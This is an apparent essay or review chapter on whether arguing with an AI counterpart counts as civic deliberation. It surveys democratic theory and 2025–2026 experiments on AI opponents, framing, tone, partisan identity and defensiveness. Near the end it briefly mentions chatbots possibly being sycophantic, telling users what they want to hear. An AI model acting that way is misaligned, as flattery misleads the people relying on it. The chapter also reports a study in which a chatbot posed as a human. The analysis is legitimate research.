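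The chatbot with the stored list of arguments against eating meat was close to an actor with a script. An LLM does better, since it can work out what a delay at the bridge implies for a lane outside Denise's shop. But if the organisers have told it to oppose anyone who rates the lane below 4, nothing she types can change which side it takes. It may grant her point about cement and still use everything she says only to build its next argument. A human debater assigned a side is in the same position. Software that only asks questions avoids this problem, but it has no opposing opinion from which to examine hers. By this definition, neither the assigned opponent nor the questioner is a full partner in deliberation.

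Denise may still be deliberating. Mercier and Landemore allow for private deliberation, and give the example of someone reading their article. A reader who tries to find and evaluate arguments on both sides is deliberating with her own representation of their opinion, though not with them. Denise can likewise deliberate with a representation of her neighbours' opinion that the software has helped her build, if she considers both sides in this way. If she spends the twenty minutes thinking up rebuttals, she has reasoned but not deliberated, however good the software was.

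### Whom people owe a reason

Suppose that Denise and three thousand neighbours all weigh both sides fairly in their private sessions. Many theorists would still deny that the town had deliberated, on grounds that have nothing to do with how well anyone reasoned:

1. A decision that binds everyone is legitimate only if the people it binds have justified it to one another.
2. An automated counterpart does not live under the decision or answer for it.
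3. So a town can't make its decision legitimate by having each resident argue with a counterpart.

The first premise is central to deliberative democracy as a theory of political authority. Joshua Cohen, one of its founders, wrote in 1989 that a democratic association justifies its terms through "public arguments and reasoning among equal citizens". Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call the underlying duty reciprocity, meaning that citizens who impose a law on one another must give reasons that the others could accept.

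When Denise learns from the software that the evening bus takes 25 minutes to cross town, she can reply however she likes, because the software doesn't depend on the bus. But if a nurse asks why she should spend 25 minutes getting home so that Denise's customers can park, Denise owes her an answer that makes sense from the nurse's point of view. The nurse also owes Denise such an answer about what happens to the shop.

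Chwalisz and colleagues go further and argue that people have to feel this obligation. They use Gillian Stamp's idea of "felt accountability", the sense of depending on the knowledge and judgment of the people one works with. To show what human contact can do, they cite the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where members heard from people whose lives the laws had affected. They find it hard to imagine a generative model having the same effect. Participants in the Habermas Machine never deal with one another directly, and Chwalisz and colleagues write that "one would be hard-pressed to call it deliberation at all".

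The second premise seems safe. The council can answer for the software, as it does for the briefing, but that doesn't make the software a fellow resident. Expert witnesses at a citizens' jury may also live elsewhere and be unaffected by the outcome, yet nobody thinks they spoil the jury. The jurors hear the witnesses and then justify themselves to each other. The argument therefore counts against a counterpart that is the only one people ever talk to, but not against one that prepares them to talk to their neighbours.

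The first premise is harder to defend as it stands. If each of the town's 40,000 residents had to justify the decision to every other, that would require nearly 1.6 billion separate justifications. No large democracy has met that standard. Jürgen Habermas thought Cohen's model too demanding for a whole society. He reserved formal deliberation for bodies such as parliaments and courts, which take up ideas from looser public debate. Most theorists accept some indirect justification of this sort, through representatives or the press.

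Anyone who accepts it will struggle to rule out software that carries reasons from one resident to another. If the nurse's own paragraph reaches Denise, and Denise's answer reaches the nurse, they have justified themselves to each other, as people can do by letter. They would miss each other's tone of voice, and perhaps the feeling of being accountable, but the reasons and replies would be their own. If the paragraphs go only to the council, this defence fails and the conclusion stands. So on this theory the software must also send residents each other's reasons, in more than summary form.

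### Mill's second demand

John Stuart Mill offers designers a standard that doesn't depend on legitimacy. In *On Liberty* (1859) he gives three reasons for engaging with views one rejects. The other view may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that one's own view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to defend their own opinion come to hold it as "dead dogma", without understanding the grounds for it. A person can gain all three benefits and still disagree at the end of the argument.

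*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype that applies these reasons to one-to-one conversations with an AI system. It is meant for issues such as abortion, immigration and war, where people's positions are part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. Each session has five stages, and separate agents running on the language model Llama-3 handle different parts of it.

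1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
3. A second agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, with core values, commitments that person won't give up, specific claims, and the main reason for rejecting the user's position.
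4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values come first.
5. Other agents analyse the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they differed, which moral considerations came up, and how much "epistemic humility" the user showed.

The third stage exists because LLMs tend to go along with the user. If one model improvised the opposing view, it might drift towards the user's wording and merely say the reverse. A profile written beforehand gives it a stable position to argue from.

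Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call the choice of what such a tool should aim for "the goal problem". For some earlier chatbots, success meant that people moved towards the middle of an opinion scale. But a move from 7 to 4 on immigration doesn't show whether the person reconsidered, got tired, or deferred to a machine that seemed to know more. CONSIDER instead aims for value clarification, in which users come to understand what they are committed to and exactly where they disagree with a coherent opposing view.

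This is a sensible aim for abortion, where asking people to meet in the middle already means opposing both camps. It suits a bus lane less well, because Denise could reasonably move towards accepting a loading bay, and because the council needs a decision, which clarifying people's values doesn't produce. The humility rating may also bring back the old goal of moving people towards the middle. If users see that the software rewards them for admitting uncertainty, some will learn to sound less sure, even though the process is meant to leave their positions alone.

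Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, and their seminar produced the paper's list of seven risks. Users might come to prefer the machine to people (displacement), or let it form their beliefs for them (belief offloading). The opposing views it presents might all come from a narrow range of moral outlooks. Arguing might harden users' convictions, or they might treat it as a game to win. Some might find the experience distressing. The last risk is techno-solutionism, the belief that a technical tool can fix a social and political problem. The paper reports no controlled trial, so nobody knows how common any of these would be.

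In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill makes a second demand that is harder for CONSIDER to meet. He says one must hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them", who defend them in earnest and as well as they can. Hearing them from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with the teachers' refutations, isn't enough.

CONSIDER derives its profile of the other side from the user's own summary, not from someone who holds the view, so the profile is closer to the teacher's version than to a believer's. It improves on the teacher's version in some ways, since it comes without a refutation and the agent keeps defending it. But people who hold a view know things about it that aren't in the standard arguments, as Denise knows where the buses get stuck. The prototype can't look up evidence, and its designers admit that it may recycle generic points.

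Mill did allow for substitutes. He says that where an important truth has no opponents left, we have to imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. CONSIDER is also the kind of "contrivance" he wished teachers had, one that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid to a student as an opponent eager to convert the student would. He gave the Socratic dialogues as an example.

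However, Mill wanted the substitute for questions on which real opponents had become scarce. Abortion and the bus lane both have plenty of opponents on each side, but according to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, few people are now willing to talk to them, because they fear for their friendships and reputations. The software serves Mill's purpose if Denise would otherwise avoid the subject, but works against it if it replaces a conversation she would otherwise have had with the nurse. CONSIDER's designers present it as preparation for talking to people, which is the right aim by Mill's standard, but they have yet to test whether users go on to do so.

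A town could come closer to meeting the second demand than CONSIDER does if the counterpart passed on residents' objections in their own words, with their permission. Denise still wouldn't hear the nurse in person, but she would be answering something a nurse believes.

### Landemore's assemblies and the critics

In Hélène Landemore's proposals for mass deliberation, people still talk to one another. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, she sets aside systems that only combine written opinions. In her view, such systems give a detailed picture of what people think, which may be a useful start, but they leave out the exchange of reasons that makes laws legitimate. The same objection would apply if each person argued with an AI separately and received nothing from the other conversations.

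Landemore starts with the Great National Debate, which the French government held in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax. About 500,000 people went to some 10,000 local meetings, and the official website gathered 1.9 million contributions. She estimates that 1.5 per cent of the population took part directly. Most of it was not deliberation, since people who posted on the website couldn't reply to one another. The local meetings drew too many retired people, men and supporters of the president, and far too few of the working-class people who had started the protests. Without facilitators, nothing checked the usual inequalities of age, gender and race.

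Landemore considers two ways to do better. One is Mass Online Deliberation, an idea of the retired Russian engineer Cyril Velikanov, in which everyone joins a single virtual room and algorithms group the proposals to make them easier to navigate. She fears that most participants would scroll passively. She prefers the second, which is to run many randomly selected assemblies at once and keep reshuffling their members. AI would facilitate, translate, check facts and organise the arguments. It could also detect when an assembly is repeating the same arguments, and carry promising ideas from one assembly to another.

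Reshuffling assemblies until everyone had met everyone would take far too long. In assemblies of 100, a French citizen would meet at most 99 new people each time, so meeting all 67 million would take about 677,000 rounds. At a day and a half per round, the length of the French regional assemblies, this would take roughly 2,800 years. Landemore suggests that having 10 to 15 per cent of the population take part might be enough, though she admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Even 10 per cent of France would fill 67,000 assemblies, while Chwalisz and colleagues count a little over 1,000 deliberative assemblies of all kinds ever held worldwide. AI could remove the shortage of facilitators, but 6.7 million people would still have to find time to take part.

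Critics think that projects like these misunderstand what is wrong with democracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that technosolutionism depoliticises public life by turning conflicts over power into problems of design. They also object to disintermediation, which cuts out parties, unions and other bodies that normally stand between citizens and the state. The French case gives them some support, because better software would not have changed who chose the topics or whether the government paid attention. The president chose the four themes of the debate, and Landemore doesn't know whether anyone in government was reading what people posted.

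Landemore can reply that people already do the main tasks she gives to AI, with similar problems of bias and privacy. Her observations in France also suggest that leaving technology out doesn't protect the weak, since confident speakers dominated the meetings that had no facilitator. She wants an ethics committee to oversee what the AI spreads, and participants to be able to trigger an investigation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* offers a more technical reply. Participants could trace each clause of a group statement to its sources and challenge it up to three times a round. People in small minorities would get up to two more challenges, and humans would have to ratify the result.

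These safeguards would help Denise if the statement left out her junction. They don't answer the critics' main objection, because she could challenge any clause and still have no say over whether the council asked about the bus lane or acted on the answer. The same is true of a public meeting in the town hall. The critics' argument is a good reason to settle who sets the question and what the council must do with the result before buying any software, but a weaker reason to prefer a meeting where Denise gets two minutes to speak.

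The critics and Landemore could agree on all of this and still not know whether a session with a counterpart improves anyone's reasoning. Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that opposition makes people examine arguments more carefully, but also that people who have to defend an opinion look for support, which can distort their judgment and help false beliefs persist. Denise might do either when the software brings up the hospital staff, and only experiments can show which is more common.

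## Experiments on framing: whether an AI opponent makes people defensive

An AI system could ask Denise to defend the parking on her street or to work out whether the town should keep it. Asking her to defend it is defensive framing, which gives the participant the task of holding a position rather than examining it. The worry is that she will only rehearse her case and finish with more arguments but no better idea of whether the lane would work.

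The rival hypothesis extends David H.'s point about private reflection to arguments with a machine. People argue stubbornly with a neighbour partly to protect their "face", or standing in other people's eyes, and they have less reason to protect it when arguing with software.

People might become defensive when they debate and still be less defensive with a machine than with a person. Separating the two effects would take four groups of participants, in which people either defend a position or examine a question, with either a human or an AI system. None of the experiments in this section has all four groups.

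Defensiveness can also take several forms, which don't always occur together. People may become more convinced of what they already thought, feel that someone is trying to pressure them, or think worse of everyone who disagrees with them.

### Arguing for and against one's own view

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether an AI opponent makes people defensive, reported in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and told them the aim was to collect opinions for training AI. Participants imagined a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, announces a political opinion, and they had to take the opposite side. The topics in the first session were postal voting,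 federal health policy, unions, and oil and gas drilling. Fourteen days later, 350 participants returned and did the same task on a new topic.

The researchers randomly varied three things among the 469 people who chatted with the AI:

- **The side.** Half argued for what they already believed, and the chatbot opposed them. The other half had to argue against their own view, while the chatbot defended it.
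- **The tone.** In a debate, the chatbot opened with phrases like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it opened with phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground.
- **The bonus.** Some people could earn an extra £1 for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it a blind spot.

The other 58 participants wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view. The typical chat lasted about sixteen minutes.

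The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Zhu and colleagues measured it by asking participants how they felt about people who agreed or disagreed with them on the issue. In earlier research on classroom debates, students became less polarized when they had to argue against their own view. Zhu and colleagues therefore predicted that arguing the other side would reduce polarization more than arguing one's own, and that a debate would increase polarization among people defending their own view.

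Neither prediction held. Among people defending their own view, the gap shrank by 0.34 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much scores vary between people) after a debate and by 0.27 after a discussion. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The experiment could still have missed a small backfire, since each of these groups had only about 117 people.

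Defending one's own view also reduced affective polarization more than arguing the other side did (*d* = 0.21, where *d* is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). This effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had defended their own view would show the larger reduction about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. People who defended their own view also moved further towards the opposing position on the issue itself (*d* = 0.20).

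The two groups heard different arguments as well as doing different tasks, so the result is weaker support for an AI that opposes Denise than it first appears. If Denise defends the parking, the chatbot gives her the case for the lane, whereas if she has to argue for the lane, it gives her an eloquent case for the parking, which she already favored. Zhu and colleagues think this is probably why arguing the other side worked less well than hoped, and the results from their essay group support that explanation. Among people arguing against their own view, those who chatted with the AI reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than those who wrote an essay alone (*d* = 0.53). The experiment suggests that hearing a good case against a position can outweigh whatever harm comes from defending it, but it doesn't show that defending it is harmless.

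Tone did matter for people arguing against their own view. Their affective polarization fell more in a discussion than in a debate (*d* = 0.26), and those in discussions also did better on empathy and support for democratic norms. Arguing against one's own view was harder, and 17.3% of the people assigned to do it never argued the side they were given. A chatbot that says "help me see what I'm missing" probably makes it easier to try out an argument one doesn't believe. The £1 bonus had no effect on affective polarization, though people in debates reported more critical reflection when it was offered.

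People who defended their own view against the chatbot scored lower on support for democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay (*d* = 0.35), even though they had warmed towards their opponents. Several things weaken this finding. Only about thirty people wrote that kind of essay, and the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Before the chat, 44% of all responses were already at the top of the scale, which left much less room for scores to rise than to fall. The people who defended their own view also showed no significant change in support for democratic norms over the two sessions together. Still, the result is a reason not to treat warmer feelings as proof that a conversation has increased support for democratic norms.

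The improvement in affective polarization had also disappeared by the start of the second session, although the questions then concerned a different issue and therefore different opponents. People who had argued against their own view showed a small rise in empathy during the two weeks between sessions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people come up with themselves may take time to influence them. They found the rise in an unplanned analysis, and the essay group they used for comparison had shrunk to ten people by then, so the result needs replication.

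The experiment also did not test whether Denise would think better if she had nothing to defend. Zhu and colleagues varied how the chatbot behaved, but even in the friendly discussions, participants had to take a side and argue for it. Their result is evidence against the idea that an aggressive opponent makes defending a position worse.

### Firm content, soft manner

A larger study of tone did find a drawback to firmness. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Each person rated four contested issues, such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. A chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini then argued against their most extreme view for at least six messages. In the firm version, the chatbot avoided wording that signals openness. In the receptive version, it hedged, acknowledged what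 the person had said and asked questions, but still gave counterarguments. A control group instead chatted about their experience with firefighters.

Both the firm and the receptive chatbot made opinions less extreme by about the same amount (*d* = 0.28 and 0.27, compared with the firefighter chat), though the effect is clear only when the two experiments are pooled. Neither experiment showed any sign that people hardened their views more against the firm chatbot than against the receptive one.

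The groups differed in how they felt about their human opponents. People who had talked to the receptive chatbot felt warmer towards someone who would disagree with them than people who had talked to the firm one (*d* = 0.55, on a scale from 0, extremely cold, to 100, extremely warm). The firm chatbot seems to have left people colder towards such opponents than a chat about firefighters did. It had insulted nobody, and participants knew it was an AI, but some of their irritation apparently carried over to real people who share its opinions.

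The receptive chatbot also made people more willing to talk to a human who disagrees with them (*d* = 0.29) and raised their intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong. The researchers measured humility on the issue with statements such as "I am open to new information." A chatbot can also raise humility without arguing. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, raised scores on a general humility questionnaire with a dialogue built on Socratic questions, and scores were still higher two weeks later. But the dialogue taught people about intellectual humility, so participants may have learned which answers sound humble.

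Tone mattered to people defending their own view in Hruschka and Appel's experiments but not in Zhu and colleagues'. One likely reason is that the firm chatbots weren't equally firm. Hruschka and Appel told theirs to use words that people find closed-minded. Zhu and colleagues' chatbot was pushy, but it finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, which may have partly offset the effect of its tone.

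*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment in which 3,231 people in Britain and the United States read LLM-written counterarguments on the issue they cared about most. They became more open to other views when the counterargument was respectful, and when it relied on evidence rather than emotion. Signalling a willingness to compromise made no significant difference, nor did coming from someone in their own party.

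An opponent may change people's minds even if they don't much like it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 83 people discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps the environment. One chatbot disagreed with whatever the person said, another always agreed, and a third gave an argument for each side. Of the people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their stance or became unsure of it, against 33% with the agreeable chatbot and 31% with the balanced one. With fewer than 30 people in each group, only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. People trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, although they often credited it with stronger reasoning.

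Song and colleagues then had everyone discuss the same question with a human research assistant, who followed a script and disagreed with them. If the opposing chatbot had made people combative, it should have shown in this conversation. People who had argued with that chatbot used agreeing phrases in 31% of their replies, compared with 49% after the agreeable chatbot. But they openly disagreed about as rarely as everyone else, in 14% of replies compared with 12%. They were less accommodating but not noticeably more combative, which might be useful preparation for a public meeting.

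These studies suggest that a council should use a counterpart that is firm on substance and gentle in wording, as Denise's was about the cement. The receptive version was no less effective at changing opinions, so a council would gain little from making the counterpart sound tougher.

### When the chatbot belongs to the other party

So far the opponent has been a chatbot with an opinion but no identity. A designer could also have it speak as a nurse who takes the bus, or as a member of the party Denise votes against. In real life, people's opinions usually match their party's, so it's hard to tell whether a listener is reacting to the argument or to the speaker's party.

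Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated the effect of a chatbot's party from the effect of its agreeing or disagreeing. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one and, independently of that, either agreed or disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues expected the conversations that broke the usual pattern, with an opponent who agreed or an ally who disagreed, to do the most good.

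The baseline was a conversation with a chatbot that belonged to the person's own party and agreed with them, since most political talk is between people who share a party and agree. The table compares the other three conversations with this baseline. Before the chat, people rated their own side 47.5 points warmer than the other on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization (points) | Satisfaction with the chat | Willingness to talk politics again |
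|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The gap shrank most, by about 11%, when a chatbot from the other party agreed with participants, mostly because they warmed towards that party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed, the gap shrank by about 7%, but mainly because they cooled towards their own side, which is a less desirable way to reduce it. The result for the predictable opponent is shaky because it disappeared when the analysis included only the roughly three-quarters of participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's side of the issue.

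On average, opinions on the issue itself didn't change in any of the groups, so a counterpart that argued against people neither hardened nor softened their positions overall. The chats were shorter than in the other experiments, which may be why opinions didn't shift. Some people may still have become more set in their views, as a few did against the less tailored versions of Chalaguine and colleagues' bot.

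Kim and colleagues scored the quality of what people wrote, using features such as how much they elaborated and how directly they responded to the chatbot. The scores were highest when a chatbot from the other party disagreed. But people also elaborate and answer objections when they are rehearsing a case, so the higher scores could reflect a good defence rather than an honest examination, and they don't prove that opposition makes people reason better.

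People enjoyed the conversations less when the chatbot broke their expectations. They were most satisfied with the chatbot from their own party that told them they were right. The drop in willingness to talk again is harder to interpret, since the question was about talking to the group that the chatbot represented. Some of the drop may only mean that people prefer talking politics with their own party. The researchers contacted people again at least four weeks later, and 82% replied. Almost every effect had gone by then, except that people who had met a dissenting ally still saw their own party as further from their own position.

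The most effective conversation in that experiment involved no opposition, so it would be a poor model for a council that wants people to weigh the other side's reasons. Asking people to find out what the other party thinks is another way to bring it in without making anyone defend anything. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, a series of studies in which a chatbot played a typical member of the opposing party and participants were asked to learn about its views.

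In one of the studies, Democrats spent ten minutes asking a "Republican" about environmental policy, while others debated the merits of cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, while the other two groups rated them at 17 (*d* of nearly 0.6). This effect is larger than any change in warmth that Zhu and colleagues found, and the participants had nothing to defend. But the two studies asked about different groups of people and made different comparisons, so the difference can't be attributed to the task alone. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having some people defend a view to a chatbot and others learn about the same chatbot's view.

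These gains also faded. In a follow-up with a five-minute chat, the effect was *d* = 0.46 immediately afterwards and 0.05 a week later, which the researchers' planned test could not distinguish from zero. A test better suited to the skewed scores suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

Another of their studies bears on Mill's demand that people hear opposing views from those who hold them. After five minutes with the chatbot on immigration, 67% of participants chose to have a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party rather than spend three minutes reflecting on their own death, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs. The difference is modest and the alternative is odd, but the choice was real, and the result suggests that a private session needn't replace talking to people and might lead to a little more of it.

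### Whether a machine is less threatening than a person

The best support for the rival hypothesis comes from what people do before a conversation starts. Lira Luttges and colleagues gave 608 participants a series of choices between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and thinking about their own death for a varying number of minutes. After each choice, the software adjusted the time spent thinking about death, until it found the point where the person had no preference. Participants knew they would have to go through with their last choice.

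That point averaged 9.65 minutes for a conversation with a live human and 5.06 minutes for one with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. So people dislike the prospect of arguing with an AI system about half as much as that of arguing with a person. The researchers suggest this is because there is "no face to manage" with an AI, but they didn't test that explanation. People might also have expected the chatbot to be politer or easier to ignore.

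In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) come closer to measuring whether people are guarded once a conversation has begun, as opposed to whether they want to avoid it. They showed people a message against their own opinion and varied only who had supposedly written it. When people thought it came from ChatGPT, they considered it less biased and its writer less intent on persuading them than when they thought it came from another participant or an expert on the subject. In further experiments, people said they were more receptive to an AI model's message than to the same one from a social media influencer or an advocacy group. However, these were single messages, and nobody had to reply.

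The closest thing to a direct test of defensiveness in a conversation had the opposite result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in Britain and the United States who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Participants debated for three rounds with a chatbot instructed to talk them out of it. Some knew that it was an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the software added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to keep up the pretence. The same model, with the same instructions, wrote the arguments for both groups.

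Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires on several kinds of defensiveness:

- Threat to freedom, with statements such as "The AI tried to force their opinion on me". This sense of threat sets off what psychologists call reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose.
- Threat to face, with statements such as "The responses I received undermined my sense of self-worth".
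- Counterarguing, the habit of looking for flaws while the other side is still making its case.

Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to reduce counterarguing and the perceived threats to freedom and face. Instead, people who knew they were arguing with an AI felt a greater threat to their freedom (*d* = 0.26) and face (*d* = 0.24). They also tended to counterargue more, but that difference wasn't significant. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell in both groups, but by nearly twice as much among people who thought they were talking to a human.

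This is evidence against the rival hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that the "human" was a machine, and those who remained may have been more trusting in general. They also made the chatbot's wording less polite so that it could pass for a person, and people may mind bluntness more from a machine. Nobody in the experiment argued with an actual human, who could have lost patience or gone off the subject.

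The human identities may explain part of the conflict with Lu and colleagues. A journalist in training has no obvious stake in what people believe about COVID-19, whereas an advocacy group wants to win. Participants in the conspiracy experiment rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and neutrality was the only measured perception that helped explain the difference in belief. People may be less defensive toward a human or an AI that seems to have no stake in the outcome. That can't fully explain the conflict, because ChatGPT also seemed less biased than an ordinary fellow participant. Ballot and colleagues suggest that opinion of chatbots may also have worsened since the earlier experiments, which used Bard and PaLM 2, names Google has now retired.

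Studies that measured only whether people changed their minds don't settle whether an AI opponent makes people defensive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, people changed their views about as much whether they thought a policy message came from an AI or a human. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes, people who believed their opponent was an AI came to agree with it more. But they guessed after the debate, so being persuaded may have led them to guess that their opponent was an AI.

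People's beliefs about the machine's purpose also matter. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a political campaign's plans for outreach to 1,800 people in Britain and 1,800 in the United States, using issues the respondents cared about. Respondents saw a greater threat to their freedom when the campaign openly meant to persuade them rather than inform them, and when a chatbot rather than a human would do the talking. None of them actually had the conversation, and a town council isn't a campaign. But a council that favours the bus lane and sends residents a chatbot to argue with them about it could easily look like one. Residents have less reason to feel pushed if the software argues equally hard against supporters and opponents of the lane, and if the council tells them so at the start.

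This evidence suggests that people would rather start an argument with a machine than with a human opponent. It is much less certain that they are less defensive during the argument, and in the one experiment where participants were asked, they reported being more defensive with the machine.

### What changes when the answer counts

Denise has more to lose than anyone in these experiments, where the participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels who knew that a chat would be over in minutes. Zhu and colleagues paid about $24 an hour and still threw out 27% of the completed first sessions for poor quality. A shopkeeper who is furious about the bus lane might put in far more effort, but might also be far harder to persuade. The results also leave out people who would refuse to argue with a chatbot.

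The timing probably also makes the effects look larger. Most of the changes above were measured within minutes of the chat, when some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Kim and colleagues treat their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting change. Fading after a month might matter less to a council than to a campaign against polarization, if residents give their final view soon after the chat. But it would matter if the council made its decision months later.

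The largest gap in these experiments is that participants' answers had no consequences. Someone who softened on gun control lost nothing, because no law would change. But if the council counts ratings, Denise's move from 1 to 3 makes the town look slightly keener on the lane that she thinks will hurt her shop. She could be privately persuaded that the buses need help and still keep her rating at 1, as a negotiator hides what she would settle for. This kind of defensiveness comes from the rating's possible effect on the decision, not from pride or feeling pushed, so neither a gentler chatbot nor privacy would remove it as long as the rating reaches the council.

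A town could test how much this matters fairly cheaply by telling a random half of its residents that the council will see their ratings, and the other half that only the researchers will. Everyone would argue with the same AI system. If the first group changed their ratings much less, the council would know that people with something at stake are partly bargaining when they answer. It might then do better to collect their reasons and use a vote to measure support.

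## Experiments that set machine conversation beside human discussion

At a deliberative poll, Denise would discuss the bus lane in a group of about ten residents, which might include the nurse. On her phone, she talks only to the software. Researchers could find out how much this matters by randomly assigning people from one pool to talk to either neighbours or a chatbot. The experiments in this section test this less directly, by comparing chats with earlier group discussions, putting a chat before a discussion, or bringing LLMs into groups of people.

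### Ten minutes of chat beside a deliberative poll

*DeliberationBench* assesses a chatbot's influence on opinion by comparing it with the effect of deliberative polls, in which participants receive balanced briefings, talk with people who think differently and question competing experts. People may agree that this is a fair way to change minds, even if they will probably never agree on which way a chatbot ought to move opinion about a wealth tax. The researchers argue that if chatbots move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls do, there is some reason to think the chatbots' influence is benign.

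The new experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls, which ran between 2019 and 2023 and had 393 to 962 participants each. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the design of chatbots. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six LLMs, and rated the proposals again. About a quarter were a control group and talked about travel instead. The average chat lasted ten minutes, and participants typically sent six or seven messages.

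The experiment tested ordinary chatbots that nobody had designed for deliberation. Their only instruction was not to reveal their model or company. Participants began with a ready-made message asking for a "discussion partner", whereas the chatbots in the framing experiments acted as opponents.

On average, opinions moved much as they had in the polls. Proposals that gained support among people who deliberated also tended to gain support among people who chatted. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the pattern came from discussing the topic and not merely from using a chatbot. Views shifted about as much whichever LLM people talked to, although participants rated GPT-5 below the other models on most measures of conversation quality.

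The polls also brought people's views closer together, but the chats did not. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points. After the chats, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and grew by 0.03 in the chats, which is effectively no change. The evidence that chats push people apart is thin, because the difference in spread between the people who discussed the topic and the travel group was just short of statistical significance. There is better evidence that the chats failed to bring the parties together, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

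### How averages can match when the reasoning doesn't

Comparing only the average shift in opinion can make a chatbot and a meeting look equally effective, even if one widens disagreement and the other narrows it. Suppose five shopkeepers rate a bus lane 2 out of 10 and five passengers rate it 8, so the average is 5 and the gap between the groups is 6. If they hold a meeting and the passengers describe their journeys home, the shopkeepers might move up to 4 while the passengers stay at 8. The average rises to 6 and the gap shrinks to 4. If each person talks privately to a chatbot instead, the shopkeepers might stay at 2 while the passengers become surer of themselves and move to 10. The average still rises to 6, but the gap grows to 8.

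Even if the gaps matched too, people might have changed their minds for different reasons. A chatbot that knows the standard facts about energy policy could reproduce the effect of a poll's briefing and none of the effect of its discussion, and the averages might still agree. Goodin and Niemeyer found that jurors' attitudes changed most in the information phase, which suggests that this could happen.

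*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for groups made up only of LLM agents, which it compares with a real deliberative poll. An exchange between agents can look like deliberation, and their opinions can match the population's, without any agent changing its stance because of what another wrote. The researchers therefore check whether the agents' positions would have changed without the exchange. The same check would be useful with people. If residents who only read the briefing shifted as much as residents who read it and then talked to the software, the conversation would have added little.

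*DeliberationBench* suggests that the chatbots may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and that this could be why the party gap didn't shrink. The study didn't test this, but the framing experiments make it plausible, since Hruschka and Appel's chatbots were told to argue against people and did make those people's opinions less extreme. If sycophancy is the cause, a chatbot that disagrees with users might narrow the gap without any human discussion.

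Another explanation is that the presence of other people is what matters. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues count a discussion as depolarizing if the average positions of the two parties move closer, whether one party moves or both do. They explain this movement using the work of the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a favoured conclusion from reasoning to be accurate. Kunda concluded that people aim for accuracy when they think their views will matter and when they have to share their reasons. People in a private chat with an AI don't share their reasons with other people, and participants in a paid online experiment know that their views won't affect anything. On this account, making the chatbot more argumentative wouldn't be enough to bring the parties closer.

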